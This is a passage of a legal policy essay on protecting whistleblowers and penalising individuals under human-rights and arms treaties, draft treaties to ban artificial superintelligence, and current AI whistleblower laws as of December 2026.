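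The protocol supports this protection by letting inspectors privately interview prisoners and anyone else who might have relevant information, including guards and doctors. It also bars states from making reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from part of a treaty. The protocol has 96 parties, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency.

Enforcement is much weaker. The protocol sets no penalty for reprisals and gives victims no way to lodge a formal complaint. The Subcommittee's reports are confidential unless the visited state asks for publication. By the end of 2025, the Subcommittee had sent states 95 reports, 58 of them public, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). If a state refuses to cooperate, the Committee against Torture, which monitors the main convention, may publish the report or make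 a public statement.

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture has tried to prevent reprisals through its working methods. Its *Policy of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2016) provides for a check for past reprisals before each visit and an information sheet to hand out during it. If inspectors learn of a threat, they can raise it with the authorities, return to a prison they have already visited, ask the national body to go back later, or suspend the visit.

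#### Nicaragua and Rwanda

When the Subcommittee visited Nicaragua in May 2014, it found that prisoners were afraid even to speak to its delegation. It asked the national inspecting body to intervene. That body confirmed that reprisals had taken place and reported what it had done about them, according to *persons deprived of their liberty*, an entry in the International Service for Human Rights' database. The Committee against Torture decided to publish the Subcommittee's report in November 2022 because Nicaragua had failed to cooperate.

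ISHR's *Detainees* reports that the Subcommittee suspended a visit to Rwanda in October 2017 because officials had obstructed it and some of the people it interviewed might face reprisals. Some prisoners had refused to talk. The Subcommittee tried to arrange a return, then terminated the visit in June 2018, the first time it had done so in more than 60 country visits. The government replied that inspectors had enjoyed full access and that its own investigation had found the allegations baseless.

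Suspending the visit may have protected prisoners who had not yet spoken, but it could do little for those who had, because the inspectors were no longer there to check on them. A government that doesn't want to be inspected could also learn from the suspension that obstruction works.

Follow-up visits also cost money. The Subcommittee planned eight visits in 2025 but could pay for only four. A state that punishes a prisoner after the inspectors leave therefore runs little risk of a prompt follow-up visit, unless its national body is independent enough to make one.

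### Four Burundian lawyers

Article 22 of the Convention against Torture allows individuals to complain to the Committee against Torture about states that have accepted the procedure. Four Burundian lawyers used this procedure after their government punished them for helping the Committee.

Four Burundian lawyers, Dieudonné Bashirahishize, Armel Niyongere, Vital Nshimirimana and Lambert Nigarura, had publicly condemned the violent suppression of protests in 2015 and fled into exile. In July 2016 they contributed to a report for the Committee's review of Burundi, and three of them travelled to Geneva for the session. Burundi objected to the use of information from civil society and refused to attend the second half of the session. That same day, a Burundian prosecutor asked for the lawyers to be disbarred, according to Scoop's *Burundi* (2025), which reproduces the Committee's press release.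 Three lost their licences and the fourth was suspended.

UN Geneva (2016) reported that two members of the Committee asked Burundi to reply by 11 August. The Committee wrote on 12 August 2016 and again in February 2017, but Burundi answered neither letter. In 2019 two of the country's most senior legal officials ordered the seizure of the lawyers' property. ISHR (2020) announced in March 2020 that it had filed a complaint on the lawyers' behalf.

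The Committee ruled for the lawyers on 21 November 2025, according to ISHR's *Burundi* (2025). It found a breach of Article 13 based on the timing and on Burundi's failure to offer another explanation, although it had no document in which an official admitted to retaliation. Burundi separately breached Article 22(3) by refusing to take part in the complaint, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations and Reprisals* (2026). The Committee called on Burundi to restore the licences and property and to compensate the lawyers.

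The ruling came more than five and a half years after the complaint and over nine years after the reprisals began. Exile had kept the lawyers out of prison in Burundi but could not protect their licences or houses there. ISHR reports that they remain disbarred or suspended and cannot return home safely.

The decision still matters for anyone drafting a clause to protect people who report. Article 13 mentions complainants and witnesses, but the Committee applied it to lawyers who had helped write a report. A treaty body that can decide complaints can therefore extend an old clause to people the clause doesn't mention. It can also draw conclusions from a government's silence, which helps people who can rarely prove an official's motives.

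When a government denies an allegation of reprisal, the Committee can do little more than write again. In January 2025 it wrote to Russia about a man who said officials were targeting him because of his complaint. Russia denied it, and the man made new allegations. In April 2026 the Committee reported that it would write again and ask his lawyer about his health.

### The Aarhus Convention's rapporteur

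The Aarhus Convention gives members of the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Its parties wanted a faster response to reprisals than a committee could provide. In June 2022 they elected Michel Forst, a former UN rapporteur on human rights defenders, as special rapporteur (Forst, 2025, *New report*). Any member of the public can complain to him, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Michel Forst is the first UN Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders*. Governments and campaign groups have reported reprisals that include dismissal from work as well as detention and violence.

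*Are Climate Activists Protected*, a legal article on the clause, argues that once someone has suffered harm, the state must produce evidence that the harm was not a response to the person's activism, even if a private party caused it. This rule would greatly help a dismissed employee, but it is a scholarly reading that governments may not accept.

Forst's first referral to the convention's Compliance Committee consists of three letters of allegation against the United Kingdom, according to No5 (2026), a set of barristers' chambers. One letter concerns a Just Stop Oil protester held for 113 days before trial, and another concerns people who protested on the M25 motorway. The third concerns a Dr Hart, who faced professional disciplinary action over his climate activism. Forst wrote that he did not see how this could be "reasonable, proportionate" or serve a legitimate purpose.

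The British government answered that none of the cases engages Article 3(8), because the convention contains no "right to civil disobedience". ELUK (2025), in a statement for campaign groups, agreed with Forst and called peaceful protest an important way to participate in environmental decisions. The Compliance Committee was due to consider developments on 23 February 2026. Its immediate task was to finish the procedure for handling the rapporteur's referrals, more than three and a half years after his election.

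The government has a reasonable point about people who block a motorway, since Article 3(8) protects the exercise of rights "in conformity with" the convention. Its position is less convincing for a doctor disciplined for peaceful activism, which could plausibly raise a question under the clause. The same wording would also make it harder for an insider to claim protection. An engineer who copies her employer's pollution records for a regulator is not clearly requesting information, taking part in a public decision or bringing a case, so the convention may protect her less than it protects neighbours who do those things.

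### What refugee law offers a reporter

A chemist who flees after exposing a weapons programme can apply for protection under the 1951 Refugee Convention. Article 1A(2) defines a refugee as someone outside her country with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" because of her race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Article 33 forbids states to send a refugee back to a place where her life or freedom would be threatened for one of those reasons. The convention at first covered only people who had fled because of events before 1951, but a 1967 protocol removed that limit.

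#### When a report counts as a political opinion

Reporting wrongdoing is not on the list, so the chemist would usually have to show that her government wants to punish her for a political opinion that she holds or that officials attribute to her. Courts have accepted such claims when the wrongdoing involved the state. In *Klinko v. Canada* (2000), the Federal Court of Appeal decided that a Ukrainian businessman had expressed a political opinion by complaining about widespread corruption among officials, even though the state did not officially condone the corruption. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), which concerned a Philippine customs officer who had exposed corrupt officials, an American appeals court said that whistleblowing is not always political but may be when it is directed at government corruption.

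By this reasoning, a chemist who exposes a secret state programme has a good argument, while one who reports a private company has a weaker case unless officials are protecting the company. Both would also have to show that they faced persecution rather than ordinary prosecution. A state may generally punish people who break its secrecy laws, so a tribunal would ask whether the sentence was excessive or whether the government was using the law to punish the chemist's opinions. Tribunals could easily reach different conclusions about the same five-year sentence.

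Her own part in the programme could also count against her. Article 1F denies refugee status to anyone if there are serious reasons to think they have committed a war crime or, before they arrived, a serious non-political crime. If a treaty obliges every state to treat making a nerve agent as a grave offence, a tribunal can more easily exclude the chemist who made the first batch. The Convention against Torture would still forbid her return if she faced a real danger of torture, whatever she had done, but it would not protect her from an ordinary prison sentence.

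#### No general right to receive asylum

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right "to seek and to enjoy" asylum from persecution. An earlier draft included a right to be granted asylum, but governments wanted to keep that decision for themselves. A UN conference in 1977 failed to agree a treaty on asylum. The Refugee Convention restricts a state's power to send refugees away, but does not oblige it to give a visa to someone who is still in their home country, which is why Norway could turn Vanunu down.

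Under a promise like the one in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, the chemist would not need to make the argument about political opinion. She would only have to show that she had reported a violation and was in danger. Other states would have to admit her as well as protect her from being sent back. The promise would be more reliable if it also barred states from extraditing her for the disclosure and specified whether her work on the weapon could disqualify her.

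The Harvard Kennedy School article proposes a faster route within existing refugee law. A panel would hear complaints from whistleblowers, and the UN refugee agency would speed up the asylum claims of those who won. The article suggests that prosecuting governments might prefer this to having a rival shelter the person, as Russia sheltered Edward Snowden after he revealed American surveillance programmes. That is a sensible point, but a chemist in danger would need somewhere safe to stay while the panel considered her case. The Burundian lawyers waited more than five years for a ruling.

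### Whether military secrecy explains the difference

Military secrecy is the obvious explanation for why arms treaties lack such clauses, and good evidence supports it. The Harvard Kennedy School article contrasts the large awards that American regulators pay to people who report financial crimes with the sentence of almost six years in prison that an Australian court gave David McBride for giving military documents to journalists.

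Treaties make similar distinctions for national security. Article 13 of the corruption convention, reprinted in Government Accountability Project and the UNCAC Coalition's *From Principle to Practice*, lets states restrict publishing information about corruption to protect national security. The Aarhus Convention lets a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm national defence, and exempt defence projects from public participation. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also leaves the protection of classified information in place.

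The torture protocol is a partial counterexample. It covers military prisons, and a state can object to a visit only temporarily, on "urgent and compelling grounds" such as national defence. Articles 15 and 21 make no exception for soldiers or secrets. In practice, though, the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture rarely inspects military sites. Only one of the more than 170 places it visited in 2024 was a military facility, according to the *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025). A guard's knowledge of a punishment cell is also of little use to a foreign army, while the method for making a new nerve agent could be very useful.

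The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test of the military secrecy explanation because it also regulates private industry. Its negotiators could have protected employees of commercial chemical plants and exempted defence laboratories, but they protected neither group, which suggests that military secrecy is not the whole explanation. Trade secrets do not fully account for this either, since people who report bribery often reveal confidential business information too.

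Part of the answer may be how inspectors get their evidence. Torture often leaves no trace that an instrument can detect, so the Subcommittee depends on people who are willing to talk. Chemical inspectors can take samples and compare a factory with its declaration. In Iraq, where testimony mattered more, the Security Council provided for private interviews and help leaving the country. The corruption convention fits this explanation less well, because bribery investigators badly need insiders, yet the convention only requires states to "consider" protecting them.

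The corruption convention's wide membership helps explain that weak wording. *Maldives at CoSP11*, by the Anti-Corruption Commission of the Maldives, counts 192 parties. They include eight of the nine nuclear-armed states. The Harvard Kennedy School article suggests that governments may have accepted Article 33 as a vague commitment in return for help recovering stolen money. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have joined the torture protocol or the Aarhus Convention, whose clauses are much stronger. The main torture convention is an exception, since the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. But the duty they accepted was to protect people who complain of torture, and the Committee later applied it more widely.

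A disarmament treaty needs the military powers as members, so its drafters cannot copy the strongest clause, because those governments would stay out. In the torture treaties, states put the stronger protection in an optional protocol, 18 years after the main convention. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention could do the same, and those that joined the protocol could protect their own chemists without waiting for Russia or the United States.

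## Draft AI treaties with clauses on individuals

Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. It would require states to penalise researchers who do banned work and to offer asylum to people who report violations. A shorter draft from 2023 would give those who report violations only "appropriate protections". Neither draft has official status, and no government is known to be negotiating a treaty like either one.

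Official talks have gone less far and mostly concern other uses of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two more years developing a possible accord on autonomous weapons. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, but the conference did not commit to binding limits. That September, world leaders at the UN had called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), writing on behalf of the campaign group Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed those calls but asked for practical solutions.

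### What the MIRI agreement would ban

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A conference version with the same title followed in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would forbid states to develop ASI, which it defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

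Since nobody can reliably predict how capable a new AI will be, the agreement limits the arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, and training above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. With 16 of these chips, a developer would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

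Better methods could let developers build a dangerous AI with less computing power, so the agreement also restricts research on training methods and AI chips. It allows work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if the work does not advance AI towards ASI.

A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions have nearly the same clauses on individuals but different overseers. The website version creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), whose council of 15 states decides most matters by majority. In the paper, the United States and China form the initial council and must both agree, while a Coalition Technical Body runs the system from day to day. The website version is probably older, because the paper's commentary still mentions an "International Superintelligence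 Agency" once.

### Penalties for researchers

Article VIII of the MIRI agreement requires each state to prevent banned research by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Article IX requires each state to have an agency that imposes penalties on researchers and organisations, and to pass whatever laws the agency needs. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter.

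Article IX does not require the penalties to be criminal, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly requires penal legislation. An agency that imposes penalties itself also sounds more like a regulator issuing fines than a court. Scher and colleagues do seem to have criminal penalties in mind. In their commentary, they warn that penalties may need to be severe and cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". None of this is in the articles, so a state could comply with non-criminal fines alone.

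The penalty clause is also too narrow, because it covers only research. A manager who ordered an enormous training run using published methods would not be doing research, so her government would have to prohibit the run, but no clause requires it to punish her. The clause is too broad as well, because "Restricted Research" includes both banned work and "controlled" work, which a state may permit under monitoring. Article IX calls for penalties to deter restricted research in general, so read literally, it would penalise scientists for work that Article VIII allows.

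Article II would also cause trouble in a criminal court. It contains a rule that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create ASI. This rule is sensible between governments because it prevents long arguments about intentions. But if a parliament copied it into criminal law, an engineer who exceeded the limits because she miscounted a training run's operations would have to prove that she was not trying to create ASI.

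In an emergency, the director-general of the technical body could also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. A scientist could therefore break the law by continuing work that was legal a week earlier. The agreement reduces this risk by requiring the national agency to tell researchers about the categories and by letting researchers ask in advance where the boundary lies. A national statute should also punish only work done after the state has published the change.

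Neither version requires a state to punish its nationals for what they do abroad, to help foreign prosecutors, or to extradite or prosecute a suspect. If a researcher moved to a country outside the agreement to continue banned work, her own government would not be required to have a law against it. The agreement relies instead on sanctions and other pressure on the country that shelters her. As a last resort, Article XII allows cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. It seems odd that the agreement authorises strikes on a data centre without requiring any state to extradite its director. The nationality rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Hague formula would give governments a much less dangerous option.

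Other recent proposals, which are not treaties, specify criminal punishment. According to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced an American bill that would ban superintelligence and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a campaign statement that calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI systems that cause catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. Punishing only executives would also let engineers report a violation without admitting to a crime of their own.

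### The whistleblower article

Paragraph 2 of Article X in the MIRI agreement is meant to protect, for example, an engineer at an American company who reports that the company is secretly training an illegal model for the US government.

#### Who qualifies, and where they can report

The article covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information. It also protects family members and close associates who help the person reporting or are at risk because of the report. This would make it harder for a government to keep the engineer quiet by threatening her relatives, a danger that the 1997 Model Nuclear Weapons Convention does not address.

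A whistleblower may report planned and attempted violations as well as completed ones. The article also protects reports of "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction", even if they break no rule. That could help someone like the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov, who exposed work on a nerve agent before any treaty in force prohibited it. But experts disagree widely about which AI work poses such a risk, so an employer could easily deny that the clause applied.

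The engineer must report in good faith, and her information must be "credible", but the article does not specify who decides what is credible. Her government could dismiss her evidence and prosecute her before anyone had checked it. The torture protocol avoids this problem in prisons by protecting information "whether true or false". An AI treaty could protect anyone who did not know that their information was false.

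The most contentious part of the article is who may receive the report. It protects people who inform the coalition "or a Party", and China would be a party. An American could therefore take evidence about a secret American programme to the Chinese government and claim protection, and a Chinese engineer could do the same at an American embassy. Neither government is likely to accept this, since it would make some espionage legal. Drafters could protect only reports made to the international body or the person's own authorities, as the model nuclear convention does, but they would then need to ensure that the international body could keep those reports secret.

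#### Forbidden retaliation and void contracts

States must "prohibit and prevent" retaliation. The listed examples include dismissal, blacklisting, loss of benefits, threats, visa cancellation, lawsuits, prosecution, imprisonment and "restriction of movement". Mordechai Vanunu, the Israeli nuclear technician, could have cited the last example to argue against the travel ban that followed his prison sentence, although Israel did not present the ban as retaliation.

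The article also voids any contract term that would limit a protected report, including non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which removes one of the simplest ways for a company to silence staff. But the article does not cancel secrecy laws. The engineer could argue that prosecuting her for revealing state secrets was a forbidden "criminal action", but she would be safer if the treaty explicitly mentioned secrecy laws.

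#### Anonymous channels

The coalition must maintain secure and confidential reporting channels that people can use anonymously. States must set up domestic channels that work with the coalition's. The coalition and the states may reveal a person's identity only when "strictly necessary" and with protective measures in place. An unauthorised disclosure violates the agreement.

Another paragraph in the paper undermines this promise by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives and forbidding it to "filter or withhold" any. If the engineer sent her evidence to the technical body, the US government would receive it too. A lawyer could argue that the specific promise to protect her name overrides the general duty to share. But if only a dozen people knew about the project, the contents of her report might identify her anyway. The version on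 the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, which has the ISIA, omits this paragraph and so protects her better.

The paper's rules on interviews have a similar weakness. Americans and Chinese would interview researchers, and officials from the researcher's own country could oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. In Iraq, UN inspectors often refused to interview scientists on similar terms, because a scientist was unlikely to expose a government whose official was in the room. The website version doesn't provide for such an observer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety for interviews, and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Those conditions would be a better basis for a treaty than interviews overseen by the researcher's own government.

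#### Asylum and travel papers

The MIRI agreement requires states to offer whistleblowers and their families "asylum or humanitarian protection", provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their secure transit. Resolution 1441 allowed UN inspectors to help Iraqi scientists and their families travel, but did not specify which country would take them. The MIRI agreement partly repeats that omission. It obliges the parties as a group without specifying which state must accept the engineer, so each could leave it to another. The wording also lets a state offer her humanitarian protection instead of asylum, and in some countries that protection may be only temporary.

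#### Mistreatment as a violation

Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement. The Executive Council could respond by ordering extra monitoring, requiring the state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. No arms treaty in force provides for consequences like these when a state punishes a whistleblower.

In the paper, though, the council needs consensus and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so the American government could block a finding that it had mistreated the engineer. In the website version, the accused government would have one vote among 15 and no veto. The engineer could not complain to the council herself under either version, so another state would probably have to take up her case.

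In the website's text, the parties also "shall prohibit" retaliation, while in the paper's they "prohibit" it. A court would probably treat both as binding, but "shall" is the usual word for a duty in English-language treaties and leaves less room for dispute.

### The 2023 compute-cap draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter treaty. Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture at the time. The treaty would prohibit AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. It would also ban human-level AI and ASI, regardless of how much computing power they needed.

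The treaty defines a whistleblower as anyone who reports "unlawful or dangerous" AI development to the state where it takes place or to "a trusted international agency". Unlike the MIRI agreement, it does not require good faith or credible information, and it does not protect someone who goes to a foreign government. But Article VI only commits states to negotiate the creation of an international agency, so a whistleblower might at first have nobody to tell except the government running the project.

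Article VIII requires each state to establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers but does not list any, so a government could pass a weak employment law and claim to have complied. The same article requires "civilian artificial intelligence developers" to share evidence of dangerous work and suspected violations. It is unclear whether "developers" means only companies, which would have to report themselves, or also their employees, who would then have a legal duty to report. The duty does not cover military laboratories.

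The treaty requires states to ban dangerous AI but not to penalize individuals. Under Article II, however, states must tell the UN Security Council about any "individual or group" suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. A suspect could thus be reported to the Council without having been charged with a crime. The article requires states to investigate credible threats, but it has no safeguard for someone suspected by mistake.

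### How the drafts compare

The table compares the two AI drafts with the 2007 text of the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. The entries for Scher and colleagues apply to both versions of the MIRI agreement.

| | Model Nuclear Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Individuals and companies are criminally responsible | States must penalise restricted research, not necessarily as a crime | States must ban the work; no penalties specified |
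| Duty to report | All persons | None for individuals | "Civilian artificial intelligence developers" |
| Immunity | No arrest, prosecution or trial for reporting | No retaliation, including "civil or criminal actions" | "Appropriate protections" |
| Anonymity | Confidential until charges are filed (in brackets) | Confidential, and anonymous if the person wishes | Not mentioned |
| Reward | The agency may pay (in brackets) | "Incentives", but none specified | None |
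| Asylum | A right in all other parties, if in danger | Asylum or humanitarian protection, including for families | None |
| Leniency | Possible for someone who confesses before the agency knows | None | None |

If states punished banned AI research only with fines, a researcher who moved abroad would rarely face extradition. The model convention's criminal offences would make extradition easier.

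The model convention's duty to report would give the engineer a defence in court. Under the MIRI agreement she would be reporting by choice and would have to rely on the ban on retaliation. That ban would probably protect her well enough in a dispute with a private employer, but it would protect her less if she revealed a classified project.

The two kinds of immunity would also lead to different trials. The model convention prevents a prosecutor from charging a whistleblower for the report itself, whatever his motive. Under a ban on retaliation, the government could argue that it would have charged her anyway, so the trial might involve a dispute about motive. However, the MIRI agreement protects her against more kinds of harm. The model convention has no specific rule against harassing her or cancelling her visa, and a foreign employee who lost her visa could be forced to leave the country.

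Anonymous channels would help most at the beginning, when inspectors need only a location to check. Unlike the model convention, the MIRI agreement would protect the engineer's name even after prosecutors filed charges. But an anonymous engineer would find it hard to claim asylum or challenge her dismissal, since she would have to show that she made the report. A treaty could solve this by letting the agency give her a private receipt.

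The model convention gives the engineer an individual right to asylum but does not mention her family. The MIRI agreement covers her family and does not require proof of danger, but it does not give her a claim against any particular country. A clause that combined the individual right with protection for her family would be stronger than either.

The lack of leniency for participants who report violations may be the most serious omission in the AI drafts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Anyone who could describe a secret project in detail would probably have taken part in it. The MIRI agreement would protect an engineer from retaliation for reporting such a project, but not from penalties for her earlier research. Severe penalties would therefore give her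 a stronger reason to stay silent.

Drafters could start from Article IX, which requires a secure system for reporting "inadvertent discoveries", such as a scientist's chance discovery of a much cheaper way to train AI. The article does not exempt the scientist from punishment for reporting the discovery, but drafters could easily add that exemption and then extend it to people who left a banned project and reported it promptly.

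### The authors' doubts and the objections

The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law" and presents the text as an illustration that they expect experts to redraft. The problems with penalties, information sharing and voting suggest that redrafting is necessary, although most of them would take only a few words to fix.

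Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers but warn that people may see this as paying citizens "to defect on their own countries". Their commentary on Article IX mentions financial incentives under Article X, but that article contains none. Leaving payments out makes the agreement easier for governments to accept, but an engineer may need money as much as a visa if she expects never to work in her field again.

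On asylum, they acknowledge that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to clearly cover people who report AI violations. They cite two American precedents, a 1949 law that admitted up to a hundred defectors a year and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. These laws show that governments can admit specialists quickly when they want the specialists' knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that a government would accept someone who had embarrassed an ally or had nothing useful left to tell.

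*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic. It rates the feasibility of whistleblower programmes with asylum guarantees as high and estimates that they would take less than a year. That seems realistic for a secure reporting channel but less so for a binding promise of asylum, since a UN conference failed to agree a general treaty on asylum in 1977.

A harder problem is that a small project may have few potential informants. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that compliance would be difficult to verify. The MIRI paper adds that work on alternative kinds of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Miotti, who still called for an international ban in a June 2026 Persuasion article, warned that within a few years the resources needed might become too small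 to monitor. Inspectors would then depend more on people's reports, but fewer people would be in a position to make them.

Critics may also object that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse its powers to track researchers and monitor training. They reply that uncontrolled development of ASI carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could concentrate power in a few hands. Even if that is true, a government could still use the monitoring system to identify an engineer who reported a violation. The website version increases this risk because it allows officials to monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. A treaty could forbid states to use such records to identify informants.

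Both the 2025 paper and the 2026 conference version state that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the agreement, and treat this as the most immediate objection. MIRI's *Summary* answers that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or near miss, and proposes that the United States and China begin with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and warning each other of large training runs. Its outline of those steps does not include protecting whistleblowers, which could come early because a country can ban retaliation and open a reporting channel under its own law, without waiting for a rival to agree.

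## Whether such clauses would work for employees of AI developers

People who work for AI developers already have some legal protection when they report wrongdoing. By December 2026, the European Union had a broad whistleblower law that covered AI, and California had a narrower one. A US federal bill was still before Congress. None of the three covers reports to a foreign government or a treaty body. No country appears to make it a crime for an engineer to train a powerful general-purpose model.

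### Whistleblower laws in December 2026

| | EU AI Act and 2019 directive | California's SB 53 | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | Security flaws, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to a specific danger |
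| To whom | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and sometimes the public | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models on the European market. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Koivula and Koch write in a guide for potential whistleblowers that this explicit protection begins on 2 August 2026.

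The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* protects an engineer who had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true, even if an investigation later finds nothing. It also covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. Koivula and Koch explain that if her employer dismisses her afterwards, the employer must show that the dismissal was unrelated to her report.

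Without such a rule, an employee will find it hard to prove her employer's motive. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. They write that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

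The AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models, also takes reports directly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure online tool for people who work with AI providers. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback on any action can take three months, or six in exceptional cases.

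Under Article 3, the directive does not affect a country's power to protect its "essential security interests" or any national law on classified information. The AI Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so neither law would help an engineer on a secret state project. Koivula and Koch add that nobody knows yet whether the protection covers risks from a model that a developer uses only internally. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' versions of the directive.

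SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects far fewer people. Its main whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for critical safety risks, so they leave out most of the engineers who build and run the models. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Their summary omits that the statute also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself, such as a company lying about its safety measures, which are easier to document than a future catastrophe.

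The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect someone who warns of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the conduct they report is legal. Sayidali and colleagues note that the Whistleblower Protection Act has used this test for decades but covers only government employees. Laws for private-sector workers generally protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, so they do not cover most AI safety warnings.

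Legisletter's *S. 1792* says that under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could win back her job and double her lost pay. The bill offers no reward for reporting. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would cover independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed for the annual defence bill in June 2026.

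Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November. Congress had also not finished the defence bill by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Grassley's supporters may have to start again.

### Penalties for individuals

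Engineers do not face prison under European or Californian law for training a model. The EU's AI Act allows fines on companies that supply general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation on large developers. Individuals can already go to prison for some related conduct, such as smuggling AI chips in breach of American export controls.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a criminalization clause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would pause training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for ten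 years. The bill has not advanced beyond committee.

Other proposals in Congress concentrate on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to make the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no clause that makes violations a crime or protects people who report them. It also excludes national defence and most research and development, so a secret training run would largely fall outside it.

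Six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it cannot create a crime or give an employee a right to keep her job. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An employee might tell an auditor what she knows, but she would still need a law to protect her from dismissal.

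### An undeclared training run

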